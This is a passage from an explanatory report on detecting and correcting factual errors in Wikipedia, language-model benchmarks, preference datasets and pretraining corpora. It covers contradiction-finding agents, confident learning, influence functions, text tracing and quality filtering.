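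CLAIRE is an agent, a language model that chooses and carries out a series of actions. It searches Wikipedia for passages related to a claim and uses what it finds to choose the next search, for up to ten steps. Two other actions help it avoid misunderstandings. "Clarify" looks up people or things with similar names and describes how they differ, while "explain" uses a language model to explain an unfamiliar term, such as the tie-break rules in tennis. CLAIRE then gives the claim an inconsistency score from 0 to 1 and shows its evidence to a person.

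Eight experienced Wikipedia editors tried CLAIRE as a browser extension. Each spent 30 minutes looking for inconsistencies in one article with CLAIRE and 30 minutes on another without it, using any search engine or chatbot they liked. The order was random. With CLAIRE they found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour, and seven of the eight felt more confident in their findings. The trial was small, and the researchers had chosen articles they knew contained several inconsistencies, so editors might gain less on ordinary pages. Some participants complained about false alarms and slow processing.

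### What kinds of contradiction turn up

Semnani and colleagues also built a test set called WikiCollide. They took 10,000 short passages from important Wikipedia articles and used a model to split them into 89,300 claims. A rough automatic filter kept 1,880 claims that looked inconsistent. Annotators then compared each of these with its source paragraph and kept the 955 that matched. The rest, nearly half of the candidates, were extraction mistakes. A search for contradictions also finds these mistakes because a badly extracted claim is likely to contradict the rest of Wikipedia.

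Of the 955 claims, 331 were inconsistent. More than half of these (54.7%) involved numbers, including 23.0% that differed by a single unit, often a year. In a larger numerical inconsistency, one article said the architect Lúcio Costa was 29 in 1936, but he was born in February 1902 and was at least 33. Logical conflicts made up 17.5%, and differing definitions 10.6%. The rest concerned time (7.9%), the identity of a person, organisation or place (6.0%), categories (2.1%) and locations (1.2%).

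The main measure of the automatic systems was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Lowering the score threshold for flagging a claim catches more contradictions but also flags more consistent claims. The curve plots the share of inconsistent claims flagged against the share of consistent claims flagged at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen inconsistent claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen consistent one. Random scores give 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

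CLAIRE, the best system, scored 75.1%, so it ranked about a quarter of such pairs the wrong way round. Two simpler systems, which search once and then judge, scored 73.0% and 72.2%. With a fixed threshold, CLAIRE classified 69.3% of the test claims correctly, while labeling every claim consistent would have been right 59.0% of the time. These results probably understate what a current system could do on ordinary text, because GPT-4o, the model behind CLAIRE, was two years old by late 2026 and the filter had already removed the easy claims.

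All the systems confused people with the same name. One passage lists a Jonathan Browning, born in 1859, among the half-brothers of the gunmaker John Browning. Their father, a gunmaker also called Jonathan Browning, was born in 1805. A careless checker could treat the two Jonathans as one man and report conflicting birth years. CLAIRE also wrongly flagged rounding, translated titles and differences of opinion as contradictions.

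### How much of Wikipedia is inconsistent

To estimate how common contradictions are, Semnani and colleagues drew 700 claims at random from Wikipedia articles. CLAIRE flagged 44, and people confirmed 23 of those. The estimated rate is 23/700, or 3.3%. For a proportion *p* in a sample of *n*, the 99% margin of error is

2.576 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 2.576 × √(0.033 × 0.967/700) ≈ 0.017

The rate is therefore 3.3%, with a range of 1.6% to 5.0%. Across the whole encyclopedia, that would be between 37.6 million and 121.9 million claims.

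The researchers call 3.3% a lower bound because CLAIRE may have missed contradictions among the 656 claims it didn't flag. This is slightly too strong, because the sample could by chance have contained more contradictions than usual. With 99% confidence, the data support a minimum of about 1.6%.

The share of claims that are false could be higher or lower than the share that are inconsistent. It could be lower because, when two claims contradict each other, the one in the sample may be true. If every contradiction paired one true claim with one false claim, only about half of the inconsistent claims would be false. The share could be higher because this method can't find a false claim that nothing else in the corpus contradicts. For example, it would miss the wrong year for the Halvern strike if no other document mentioned the strike.

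When two statements conflict, deciding which is wrong requires a source outside the corpus, preferably the original record. Counting the pages that support each version isn't reliable, because people may just have copied one version more often. Sometimes an editor shouldn't choose either version. One Wikipedia article dated the first readable sentence in Egyptian to the 28th century BC, and another dated it to about 2690 BC, which is in the 27th. A third said "28th or 27th century", which may be the most accurate version.

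### Errors that people make

Much research on error detection concerns mistakes in text written by models, which differ from the mistakes people make. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, sorted 234 corrections that the Japanese newspaper Nikkei published between 2020 and 2023. Of these, 121 fixed wrong words, 79 fixed wrong numbers, 30 changed a whole phrase, and 4 fixed grammatical errors.

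The most common type of error was a wrong name, with 57 cases, such as Washington State for Oregon. In another 23, the writer chose the wrong Japanese characters for the right sound, like writing "Stephen" for "Steven" in English. Fifteen had the wrong number of digits (2 tons for 20,000), and 11 had the wrong unit or period (a price per barrel that should have been per gallon). Only one of 620 examples in two collections of model errors fitted any of the last three types. A detector developed on model errors could therefore be poor at finding these types in a human-written corpus.

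Iwamoto and colleagues then planted errors of the common types in Nikkei articles by replacing words and numbers, and asked models to mark the wrong words without searching for evidence. The best model, GPT-5.4, achieved a word-level F1 of 52.0%. Of the words it marked, 78.7% were wrong (precision), but it found only 38.8% of all the wrong words (recall). It did best on errors that the surrounding text exposed and much worse on those that required outside knowledge, which were the majority. Training a model with eight billion parameters on planted errors raised its F1 from 10.9% to 36.2%.

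GPT-5.4's F1 fell to 16.9% on 147 real errors that the newspaper had corrected. The newspaper's staff had missed these errors before publication, so they were probably harder to spot than random replacements. Planted errors make a test easy to score, but the scores can greatly overstate how well a checker will do on real text.

### Checkers since GPT-5

Other recent tests look better, partly because they differ in what the checker can consult and what counts as an error. Every day for a month, Bayer gave ChatGPT 5, which could search the web, the article featured on Wikipedia's main page and asked it to find at least one error. It found what Bayer considered a real error in 28 of 31 articles, even though featured articles are among the encyclopedia's most carefully reviewed. Bayer confirmed 38 of its 56 objections, or 68%. Several false alarms occurred because the software misread page formatting.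 Human review wasn't perfect either. Another editor argued that a sentence Bayer had corrected, about two old British coins, wasn't wrong, and that the new wording expressed a doubt absent from the source.

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used GPT-5 twice on published AI papers, first to list objective mistakes and then to remove false alarms. Human experts confirmed 263 of 316 flagged mistakes, a precision of 83.2%. To measure recall, the team inserted 90 mistakes into copies of their own papers, and the checker caught 60% of them. Many of the real mistakes were in formulas and derivations, which a model can check from the paper itself.

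CLASH, which Sami and colleagues published in November 2026, is one of the newest systems for finding contradictions. A set of 1,755 policy clauses contains more than 1.5 million pairs, too many to judge one by one. For each clause, CLASH has a model write a sentence that would contradict it, then ranks other clauses partly by their similarity to that sentence. This raised the share of planted contradictions that appeared in the top 20 results from 81% to 88% on the local government's policies. A model then screens about 31,000 pairs, and a second check examines the remaining pairs in context.

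The best F1 scores were between 0.84 and 0.92 on three collections. Giving a model a whole document and asking for its contradictions found over 90% of them, but precision was below 14%. In two of the three collections, however, the researchers had written the contradictions themselves. When they ran CLASH on 750 pages of US Defense Department personnel rules with no planted contradictions, only two of 30 candidates were real conflicts.

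Checking is also becoming much faster. In *Manual fact-checking is over*, Caulfield (2026) reports that an agent checked 82 photos from social media overnight, with results "far beyond what even one person in a thousand could do". Caulfield built the agent, and its results on photos may not carry over to a text corpus. But Caulfield's observation that most fact-checking repeats earlier work also applies to text, so an editor should group claims with the same meaning and check each group once.

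An agent can also look for patterns of defects instead of checking single claims. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026), an agent searches a Slovak web corpus for defects that recur across documents or sites. It has to inspect examples, measure how much of the corpus each defect affects, and note which text its search flags wrongly. This approach suits consistent errors, such as one website's reversed dates, because a single search could find them all.

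### Why most flags can be wrong

False claims are usually a small minority, so even a good checker can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose, using the Wikipedia figure for convenience, that 3.3% of a million claims are false. A checker that catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones would flag 26,400 false claims and 48,350 true ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
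|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 26,400 | 6,600 | 33,000 |
| True claims | 48,350 | 918,650 | 967,000 |
| Total | 74,750 | 925,250 | 1,000,000 |

Only 26,400 of the 74,750 flags are right, or about 35%. These rates are invented but plausible. In the random sample from Wikipedia, CLAIRE wrongly flagged 21 of at most 677 consistent claims, or about 3%, and 52% of its flags were right.

Deleting every flagged claim would remove nearly two true claims for each false one. Deleting every document with a flag would be worse. If each true claim has an independent 5% chance of being wrongly flagged, a page of 20 true claims has a 64% chance of getting at least one flag (1 − 0.95²⁰). Both methods would also remove a larger share of the true claims about people who share a name and subjects with little evidence online, because a checker makes more mistakes about them. A corpus often states facts about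 these people and subjects only once.

Reducing false alarms makes a checker's flags more reliable than catching more errors does. If the checker caught every false claim but still wrongly flagged 5% of true ones, 41% of its flags would be correct. If it still caught 80% of false claims but wrongly flagged only 0.5% of true ones, 85% would be correct. Adding a second checker can also reduce false alarms. If each checker caught 80% of false claims and wrongly flagged 5% of true ones, and their mistakes were independent, about 90% of the claims flagged by both would be false, but those flags would cover only 64% of the false claims. In practice, two models may make the same mistake, such as confusing the same two people named Browning, so the gain would be smaller. A second checker that uses different evidence should help more than running the first one again.

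For human review, 35% is quite useful. Semnani and colleagues' paid annotators took an average of 6.5 minutes per claim. At that speed, reviewing the 74,750 flags would take about 8,100 hours, or a year of full-time work for four people, compared with 108,000 hours for all one million claims. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim for three annotators to check each one from scratch. At that rate, checking the flagged claims would cost about $560,000.

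No developer could review a whole pretraining corpus this way. Even at one claim per hundred tokens, Olmo 3's six trillion tokens would contain 60 billion claims, and the same checker would flag about 4.5 billion of them. Reviewing those would occupy more than 240,000 people for a year. Reviewers should therefore start with flags that have both a high confidence score and a high priority for repair, such as a flag on a false claim that two medicines are safe to take together.

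## Using a trained model to find bad training examples

Checking claims against evidence is slow, and some claims have no evidence to check. A trained model can also help find errors. If it has learned from thousands of examples which answers go with which questions, an example it gives a very low probability may be wrong. This works best where each input has a label or an answer, as in fine-tuning sets, preference ratings and benchmarks. For pretraining text, researchers usually start with a model's false answer and look for the training documents that led to it.

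### Confident learning

In *Confident Learning*, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) described a method for finding wrong labels and released it as free software. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 claims, each labelled "true" or "false", and some of the labels are wrong. The method starts by splitting the claims into, say, four parts. A classifier trains on three parts and predicts the probability of each label for the claims in the fourth. This repeats until every claim has probabilities from a model that didn't train on it. Otherwise, the model could have memorised the wrong labels.

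Each label *j* then gets its own threshold, which is the average probability of *j* across the *n*ⱼ examples that carry that label:

*t*ⱼ = (1/*n*ⱼ) × Σ *p*(*j*; *x*), summed over the examples *x* labelled *j*

Suppose the model gives claims labelled "false" an average probability of 0.70 for "false", which the method uses as the threshold for that label. If a claim labelled "true" gets 0.75 for "false", the method counts it as one that should probably be labelled "false". A claim labelled "true" that got 0.65 for "false" wouldn't count as an error, even though the model rates "false" as more likely, because 0.65 is below the threshold. Separate thresholds for each label help because a model can be more confident about one label than another. If an example passes more than one threshold, the method uses the label with the highest probability.

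The counts go into a table of given labels against likely true ones. These are invented:

| Given label | Likely "true" | Likely "false" | Below both thresholds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "True" | 540 | 30 | 30 | 600 |
| "False" | 20 | 340 | 40 | 400 |

The method estimates the number of errors by scaling the counts in each row up to the row's total. In the first row, 30 of the 570 counted claims look wrong, which becomes about 32 of 600. In the second, 20 of 360 becomes about 22 of 400. The total estimate is 54 wrong labels, or 5.4%.

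The method can pick out the 54 suspects by ranking all the claims by margin. A claim's margin is the probability of its given label minus the highest probability of any other label. The claim in the example has a margin of 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.50. Reviewers start with the lowest margins.

### When the model is wrong

Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds every wrong label and flags no correct ones if two conditions hold. The first is that the chance of a mistake depends only on the true class. For example, people may label leopards as jaguars more often than as bathtubs, but no leopard photo can be more likely than another to be mislabeled. The second is that the predicted probabilities fall on the correct side of their thresholds. Real data can violate both conditions.

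The method can miss a coherent error because the model learns it. Suppose 200 claims from one health website are all wrongly labeled "true". If the data is split into four parts, each part contains about 50 of them. The model then always trains on about 150 and may give the other 50 a probability of 0.95 for "true", so none of them looks suspicious. If ten similar claims are correctly labeled "false", the method may flag those ten instead. It is therefore better at finding random errors than coherent ones, which usually do more damage.

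A rare but correct example can look like an error. Wombats produce cube-shaped droppings, but a model trained on little text about wombats might give that claim 0.75 for "false", the same as the wrongly labelled claim. Image datasets have the same problem with unusual views, such as a runway photographed from an aeroplane's cockpit and labelled "airplane". *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) compared the method with human judgement on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos, and its experiments suggest that the method often flags different errors from the ones people recognise. An editor should therefore have someone look at a flagged example before deleting it.

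### What audits of test sets found

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning to flag likely label errors in ten well-known datasets of images, text and audio. Five online workers judged each flagged item that was reviewed, choosing the given label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers thought it applied. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags, and at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The error rate ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10.1% for doodles. In a set of 25,000 film reviews, 725 of the 1,310 flagged labels were wrong. The human checks cost only $1,623, because judging an image took about five seconds.

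Experts then reviewed 1,934 photos from ImageNet, a large image dataset, including 1,000 that the method had not flagged. They judged 41.4% of the flagged labels wrong and 16.0% of the others, so a reviewer would find 2.6 times as many wrong labels by checking flagged photos as by checking the same number of unflagged ones. But the method left 89% of all the photos unflagged, which implies that it caught only about a quarter of the wrong labels. More than half of the wrong labels it missed were on photos that fitted two labels, where the given label was incomplete but not false.

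For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had fourteen experts read 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test for language models, without first filtering for likely errors. They estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions have an error, such as a wrong answer key, two correct options or missing context. In virology the rate was 57%, and one faulty question implied that the way to prevent Ebola outbreaks was to send the American army to West Africa.

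In law and formal logic, some models matched the answer key at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorised the questions during pretraining. A model that has memorised a wrong answer would not help find the error.

Later audits found higher error rates in harder tests. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, which are expert-level problems in many subjects. Experts reviewed each question, and the researchers ran several models on it eight times each to see where their answers differed from the key. Two teams then independently proposed repairs, and another group of experts chose the final version. The experts passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the explanation given with an answer, which doesn't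 count towards a model's score.

FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics from the research group Epoch AI, had similar flaws although expert mathematicians had written and vetted it. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A full human review was to follow. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the test.

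Harder questions are more difficult to check, which probably explains part of the increase. Models have also become good enough for their disagreement with an answer key to be informative. On Humanity's Last Exam, models' stated confidence in their answers rose by 2 to 11 percentage points on average when experts repaired a faulty question, so low confidence can point to a badly worded question. High confidence in an answer that differs from the key is a better sign that the key is wrong.

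A simple version of this check needs no training. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), researchers gave statistics exams to several models and reread every multiple-choice question that at most one model answered correctly. Two of the 73 answer keys were wrong. The other suspicious questions were hard, depended on an image, or referred to another question. Even a full human review can miss errors. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports evidence of faults remaining in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test that people had already checked.

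### Errors in human preferences

Confident learning needs labels that mean the same thing throughout a dataset. In preference data, the label records only which of two answers a rater chose, so an average over all examples labelled "first answer" is not very informative. Newer methods compare each choice with choices in similar conversations.

Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, did this for HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two chatbot answers. For each of its 160,800 training pairs, a program finds the 15 most similar prompts. It measures how probable a language model rates the recorded choice, then puts one of the similar examples in front of the conversation and measures again:

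shift = log *P*(choice | similar example, conversation) − log *P*(choice | conversation)

If the probability falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the shift is log 0.5, or about −0.69. The program averages the shifts from the 15 neighbours, compares the result with the neighbours' own averages, and flags extremely low or high values. A very low value means the choice looked ordinary on its own but conflicts with what raters chose in similar cases. A very high value usually means the model gave the choice a low probability to begin with, and the examples only partly offset this.

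The program flagged 8,500 pairs. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared each one with the neighbour that contradicted it most, and judged 32.4% of the flagged pairs faulty, against 14.9% of randomly chosen ones. In some, the rater had preferred harmful instructions to a safe refusal. Filters that score each pair alone missed more than 99% of the choices that only a comparison with neighbours exposed.

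Song and colleagues used a related test on HelpSteer2, where people had rated single answers from 0 to 4. They looked for top-rated answers that, when shown as examples, made the model worse at predicting other top-rated answers. They then paired these with similar low-rated answers. The judge found the same flaw in both answers in 18 of 70 pairs, compared with 4 of 70 in a random control. The flaws included invented citations and wrong dates. Raters may have missed these because the answers were fluent and well formatted.

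Rare examples need protection here too, because a prompt about an unusual subject has no close neighbours to check it against. The program counts how often each prompt appears among the nearest neighbours of other prompts, and exempts the 1.5% that appear least often from deletion.

Repairing the flagged pairs had a small effect. A model trained on the original data agreed with 68.45% of the human choices in the test set. After the researchers reversed the choices that the judge had marked as backwards and deleted the pairs in which both answers were bad, agreement rose to 68.96%. Deleting every flagged pair except the protected ones, regardless of the judge's verdict, gave 68.79%, although the judge had cleared about 60% of the deleted pairs. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the difference between the two repairs may be due to chance.

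It is still unclear how much of HH-RLHF is wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates 39%. In *RLTHF* (2025), researchers trained a reward model, which scores answers, on all the human choices, then reversed the 25% of choices where the model scored the rejected answer higher. Song and colleagues' judge faulted about 15% of randomly chosen pairs. The estimates probably differ because each counts a different mix of clear mistakes and matters of taste.

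The reversal in *RLTHF* is somewhat circular, because the reward model learned from the same choices it was correcting, but the reversal still helped. Models trained on the reversed choices beat a baseline in 55.7% of comparisons, up from 51.0% with the original choices. On a second dataset, of summaries, the win rate rose only from 59.4% to 60.2%.

### How wrong answer keys distort a test of a repair

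Suppose that the answer key is wrong for 6.5% of a test's questions, and that repairing the training corpus raises a model's true accuracy from 70% to 80%. Correct answers to the miskeyed questions are marked wrong. If the model rarely matches a wrong key by chance, its score rises from about 65.5% to 74.8%. The test slightly understates the gain but still shows that the repair worked.

Wrong answer keys do more harm when they repeat an error in the training corpus. Suppose ten test questions concern a false medical claim, and six of the answer keys came from a textbook that makes the same claim. A model that has learned the claim scores six out of ten. After a perfect repair, it answers all ten correctly but scores only four, so the repair appears to have damaged the model.

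Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 models on 1,428 ImageNet photos whose labels people had corrected. NASNet-large ranked first under the original labels but 29th under the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. One suggested explanation is that larger models learn the labellers' systematic mistakes better. The selection of photos may also have affected the rankings, because the corrected labels began as predictions by ResNet-50, a model related to ResNet-18. The rankings hardly changed across the whole dataset, because these photos make up only 2.9% of it.

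Zhai and colleagues found that correcting Humanity's Last Exam raised seven models' scores by 8 to 12 percentage points but did not change their ranking. On the questions with a revised problem or answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%. Some of that gain may be a selection effect, because one reason experts rechecked an answer was that the models disagreed with it.

On other tests, removing faulty questions does change how models rank. When Gema and colleagues removed them from MMLU's virology section, the largest Llama 3.1 model rose from 16th to first, though only 43 questions remained.

 

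*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an audit of database-query tasks that found that correcting the questions and answers could change how models ranked. An editor should therefore check the answer keys for the test questions related to a repair before testing the repaired model.

### Influence functions

A developer can also start with a model's false answer, such as the claim that the invented Halvern strike ended in 1887, and look for the documents that caused it. The direct test would be to retrain the model without one document, see whether the answer changes, and repeat this for every other document. Pretraining even twice for this purpose is too expensive, so influence functions estimate the effect of removing each document from a single trained model.

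Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, give the general formula. For a document *d* and an answer *a*, it is

influence(*d*, *a*) = −∇*L*(*a*) · *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*d*)

*L* is the loss, which is high when the model gives the text a low probability. The gradient, ∇*L*, has one number for each of the model's parameters, showing how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training on a document moves the parameters in the direction that lowers its loss. If the document and the answer have similar gradients, the same move makes the answer more probable. *H*, the Hessian, describes how the gradients change as the parameters move, and its inverse adjusts for gradients changing faster in some directions than in others. The result estimates how much adding the document would change the loss on the answer, so a negative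 number means that the document supports the answer.

Suppose a model has only two parameters and we ignore *H*. If the gradient is (0.4, −0.2) for the answer "1887" and (0.3, −0.1) for the company pamphlet, the pamphlet's influence is −(0.12 + 0.02) = −0.14, so it makes the answer more likely. If the burial register's gradient is (−0.1, 0.3), its influence is −(−0.04 − 0.06) = +0.10, so it makes the answer less likely.

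For a model with eight billion parameters, *H* would have 64 billion billion entries, so researchers use approximations. TracIn leaves *H* out and adds up the products of the gradients at several points during training. EK-FAC replaces *H* with a simpler matrix. *TRAK* (2023) compresses the gradients and estimates *H* from the correlations between them.

Methods that work on small collections can fail on large ones. Chang and colleagues tested TRAK using mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a passage stating the fact always comes first in the results and 0.5 if it always comes second. TRAK scored 0.401 when each search covered 300 distracting passages, but 0.001 when it covered 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences.

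The paper's own method, TrackStar, scored 0.365 on the larger collection. It compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers, reduces the parts that all questions of the same type share, and scales every gradient to the same length so that long, irrelevant documents don't dominate. This made it possible to search the whole pretraining corpus of an eight-billion-parameter model, 365 million passages, although the stored gradients took up 87 terabytes.

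Gradients can also reveal wrong labels. Song and colleagues found that training moved the model in a direction that increased the loss on 56.7% of faulty preference pairs, but on only 37.0% of clean ones. But their method of showing the model similar examples needs no gradients. It took 9.7 hours of processor time on HH-RLHF, compared with an estimated 100.5 hours for TracIn.

### Searching for matching text

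A simpler approach is to search the corpus for the words of the answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this across trillions of tokens. The tool uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that follows. Because the list is sorted, a program can find a phrase by repeatedly halving the part it has to search, which takes about 43 halvings for six trillion positions.

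*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how the program splits the answer into tokens and, from the start of each word, finds the longest run of text that also appears in the corpus. It then drops any run that lies inside a longer one. For an answer about the singer Celine Dion, the matches included "Her career took off when she won the 1988". A match shows that the corpus contains those words, but not that they are true or that they caused the answer.

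Exact matching also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens but fell far behind another method on passages longer than 15, because each new name broke the match. A paraphrase would have the same effect in prose. If the pamphlet says that the strike "ended in March 1887" and the model writes that it "was over by the spring of 1887", the tool may find only short phrases that appear in thousands of other documents.

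Keyword search is more flexible. BM25, a standard method, ranks documents by how many of the query's words they contain and gives rare words more weight. It could find the pamphlet from the words "Halvern", "strike" and "1887" in any order.

### The most influential document may not state the fact

Chang and colleagues compared both approaches with Gecko, which searches for passages with a similar meaning. They tested the three methods on 5,415 facts, searching the full corpus of the eight-billion-parameter model, and measured how often at least one of the top ten passages stated the fact. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on each passage and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

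| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

Keyword search was much better at finding passages that state a fact, but the passages TrackStar found had over twice the effect on the model. In the smaller Wikipedia collection, sentences known to state the fact raised its probability by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for the passages TrackStar found. The influence test somewhat favours TrackStar because TrackStar uses gradients, which are designed to predict the effect of a small training step. The test also measures what would change the finished model, which may differ from what first taught it the fact. A document that taught the model a common fact early in training may have little effect on the finished model.

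Many influential passages supported an answer indirectly. When the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model had probably linked the first name with Ethiopia. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage said only that he was born in Amsterdam. A few passages were irrelevant, such as a podcast advertisement for a question about where Cadillac was founded. Passages that stated the fact ranked higher in larger models and later in training, so current models may rely more on them.

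The same approach can trace wrong answers. The model got 1,592 of the questions wrong, and for 28.5% of these, at least one of the ten most influential passages stated the answer it gave. Many of those answers were acceptable. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais, who is both an actor and a comedian, an actor where the test expected "comedian". For most of the wrong answers, TrackStar found no passage that made the false claim. When asked for the language of something called "Présent", the model answered "English" instead of "French", and one of the most influential passages was a web page that repeated "Sorry, this entry is only available in English". Nothing on that page is false, so a fact-checker would have no reason to flag it.

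An editor tracing a false answer should therefore begin with a keyword search, which takes little compute and is good at finding pages that contain the claim. If it finds some, correcting or removing them may help. If it finds none, an influence method can show whether the model is inferring the answer from names or common associations. If so, there is no false page to correct, and the corpus probably needs more documents that contain the right answer.

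## Removing bad data by filtering

When a search finds pages that repeat a falsehood, the simplest repair is to leave those pages out of the corpus. An editor can do this without knowing the right answer and has no new wording to check. But this also removes every true statement on those pages, so how much accurate information is lost depends on how the filter chooses pages and how the errors are spread among them.

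### From blocklists to large models

The filter that takes the least computation is a list of sites to exclude. A program checks each page's web address against the list without reading the page. The pipeline for FineWeb, a public dataset of 15 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, starts with a blocklist of adult sites (*GneissWeb*, 2025). A similar list could cover hoax-news sites. One entry removes a whole site, including false pages that a claim checker would miss, but the list can't cover sites that nobody has reported.

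Rules take slightly more computation because a program has to scan the text, although it doesn't interpret it. FineWeb drops a page if a language detector gives English a score below 0.65, or if the page contains too much repetition. Some pipelines also use word lists. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) describes the Shutterstock lexicon, a list of mostly sexual terms. Any sentence containing one of these terms is marked as toxic, so the word "sex" is treated the same way in a biology lesson as on a pornographic site.

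A perplexity filter uses a small language model to measure how surprising a page is. Perplexity is the exponential of the average −log *p* per token, so a page whose tokens all get a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. The filter discards pages above a set limit as probable noise, but it keeps a fluent hoax because its perplexity is low. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that perplexity filtering removes text in minority dialects and in languages with little text online, because the small model has seen too little of them.

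Classifiers can assess content more directly. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) used one to create FineWeb-Edu, a filtered version of FineWeb. A large model scored 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a much smaller model trained to predict those scores then rated the rest of the corpus.

*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala et al., 2025) applies the same approach to harmful content. GPT-4o labelled three million pages, and a classifier with 149 million parameters learned from about 253,000 of them. The labels separate pages that promote something harmful from pages that only discuss it, so the filter should keep an article on why people believe the Earth is flat. Misinformation falls under "ideological harm", where the classifier found 57% of the pages that GPT-4o had labelled toxic, with a precision of 64%. For sexual content, it found 88%, with a precision of 92%. GPT-4o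 itself found only 57% of the ideologically harmful pages in a set labelled by experts, and a small classifier trained on its labels reproduces such mistakes in addition to making its own.

The most expensive filter is a large model that reads every document. *LittleLearner* (2026) estimates that labelling all of FineWeb-Edu this way would cost about $46 million, even at the prices of Gemini Flash, one of Google's cheaper models. Developers can save money by running a cheap filter first. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used a word list that passed more than 90% of documents without further checks, so the classifier read only the rest. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

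### Setting the threshold

A classifier gives each page a score, and a developer has to choose the score at which to discard it. Suppose the score is a reliable probability *p* that the page is bad. Let *h* be the harm of keeping a bad page and *v* the value lost by discarding a good one. Discarding the page is better when *p* × *h* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *v*, which gives the threshold

*p* > *v*/(*v* + *h*)

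If the two mistakes are equally costly, the threshold is 0.5. If keeping a bad page is nine times as costly, it is 0.1.

Developers rarely know these costs, so they use simpler rules. FineWeb-Edu keeps pages that score at least 3 out of 5. This removes about 92% of the original dataset, according to *EngGPT2* (2026), and leaves 1.3 trillion tokens. A threshold of 2 would leave 5.4 trillion. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) keeps documents that score above the median on each of three scales. If the scales were unrelated, one document in eight would pass. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) choose the threshold with the highest F1, which gives precision and recall equal weight.

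A strict threshold can discard a lot of good data. The filter in *LittleLearner* selects text suitable for American primary schools. It lets through almost no harder text, but on two test collections it discarded 58% to 65% of the suitable documents.

Developers can also train small models on text filtered at several thresholds and compare them, though the threshold they choose then depends on the tests they use. FineWeb-Edu's largest gains were on exam-style benchmarks such as MMLU, which is consistent with filtering for educational pages.

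### What a quality score measures

Most quality scores measure style or educational value, not truth. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, reformatted web pages to look like Wikipedia articles, a change that doesn't make the pages more accurate. The FineWeb-Edu classifier reversed its decision on about 7% of them and admitted pages it would otherwise have excluded.

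These filters improve models, but *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) attributes the improvement mainly to what they remove. They favour pages that are unlike most low-quality text, and similarity to the good examples doesn't explain the gains. In some of the experiments, training on filtered web text worked better than training on the good examples themselves. A quality filter is therefore useful for removing junk, but it can miss well-written falsehoods.

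A few filters consider factual accuracy. *Gaperon* (2025) lists factual reliability and credible sources among the criteria for labelling a page low, medium or high quality, but a low label doesn't show whether the problem was accuracy or something else. Its classifier predicted the labels with an F1 of 75%. *Edu-QuRating* has a separate score for factual accuracy. It rates a document in chunks of 512 tokens and averages the results, so one false sentence in a long article hardly changes the document's score.

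The benefit of filtering may also shrink as training budgets grow. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports evidence that, with enough computing power, no existing filter is likely to beat training directly on Common Crawl, because filters also remove text that a large model could use. This result concerns overall performance and doesn't show that false claims leave large models unaffected. Krestnikov's small models showed no preference for the truth over a consistent false rule.

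### Scattered errors

Whole-document filtering works badly when errors are spread thinly. Suppose 3.3% of claims are false, borrowing the rate at which Semnani and colleagues found Wikipedia claims to be inconsistent, and that each claim is false independently of the others. The chance that a document with *n* claims has at least one false claim is

1 − 0.967ⁿ

| Claims in the document | Chance of at least one false claim |
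|---|---|
| 5 | 15% |
| 10 | 29% |
| 20 | 49% |
| 40 | 74% |
| 100 | 97% |

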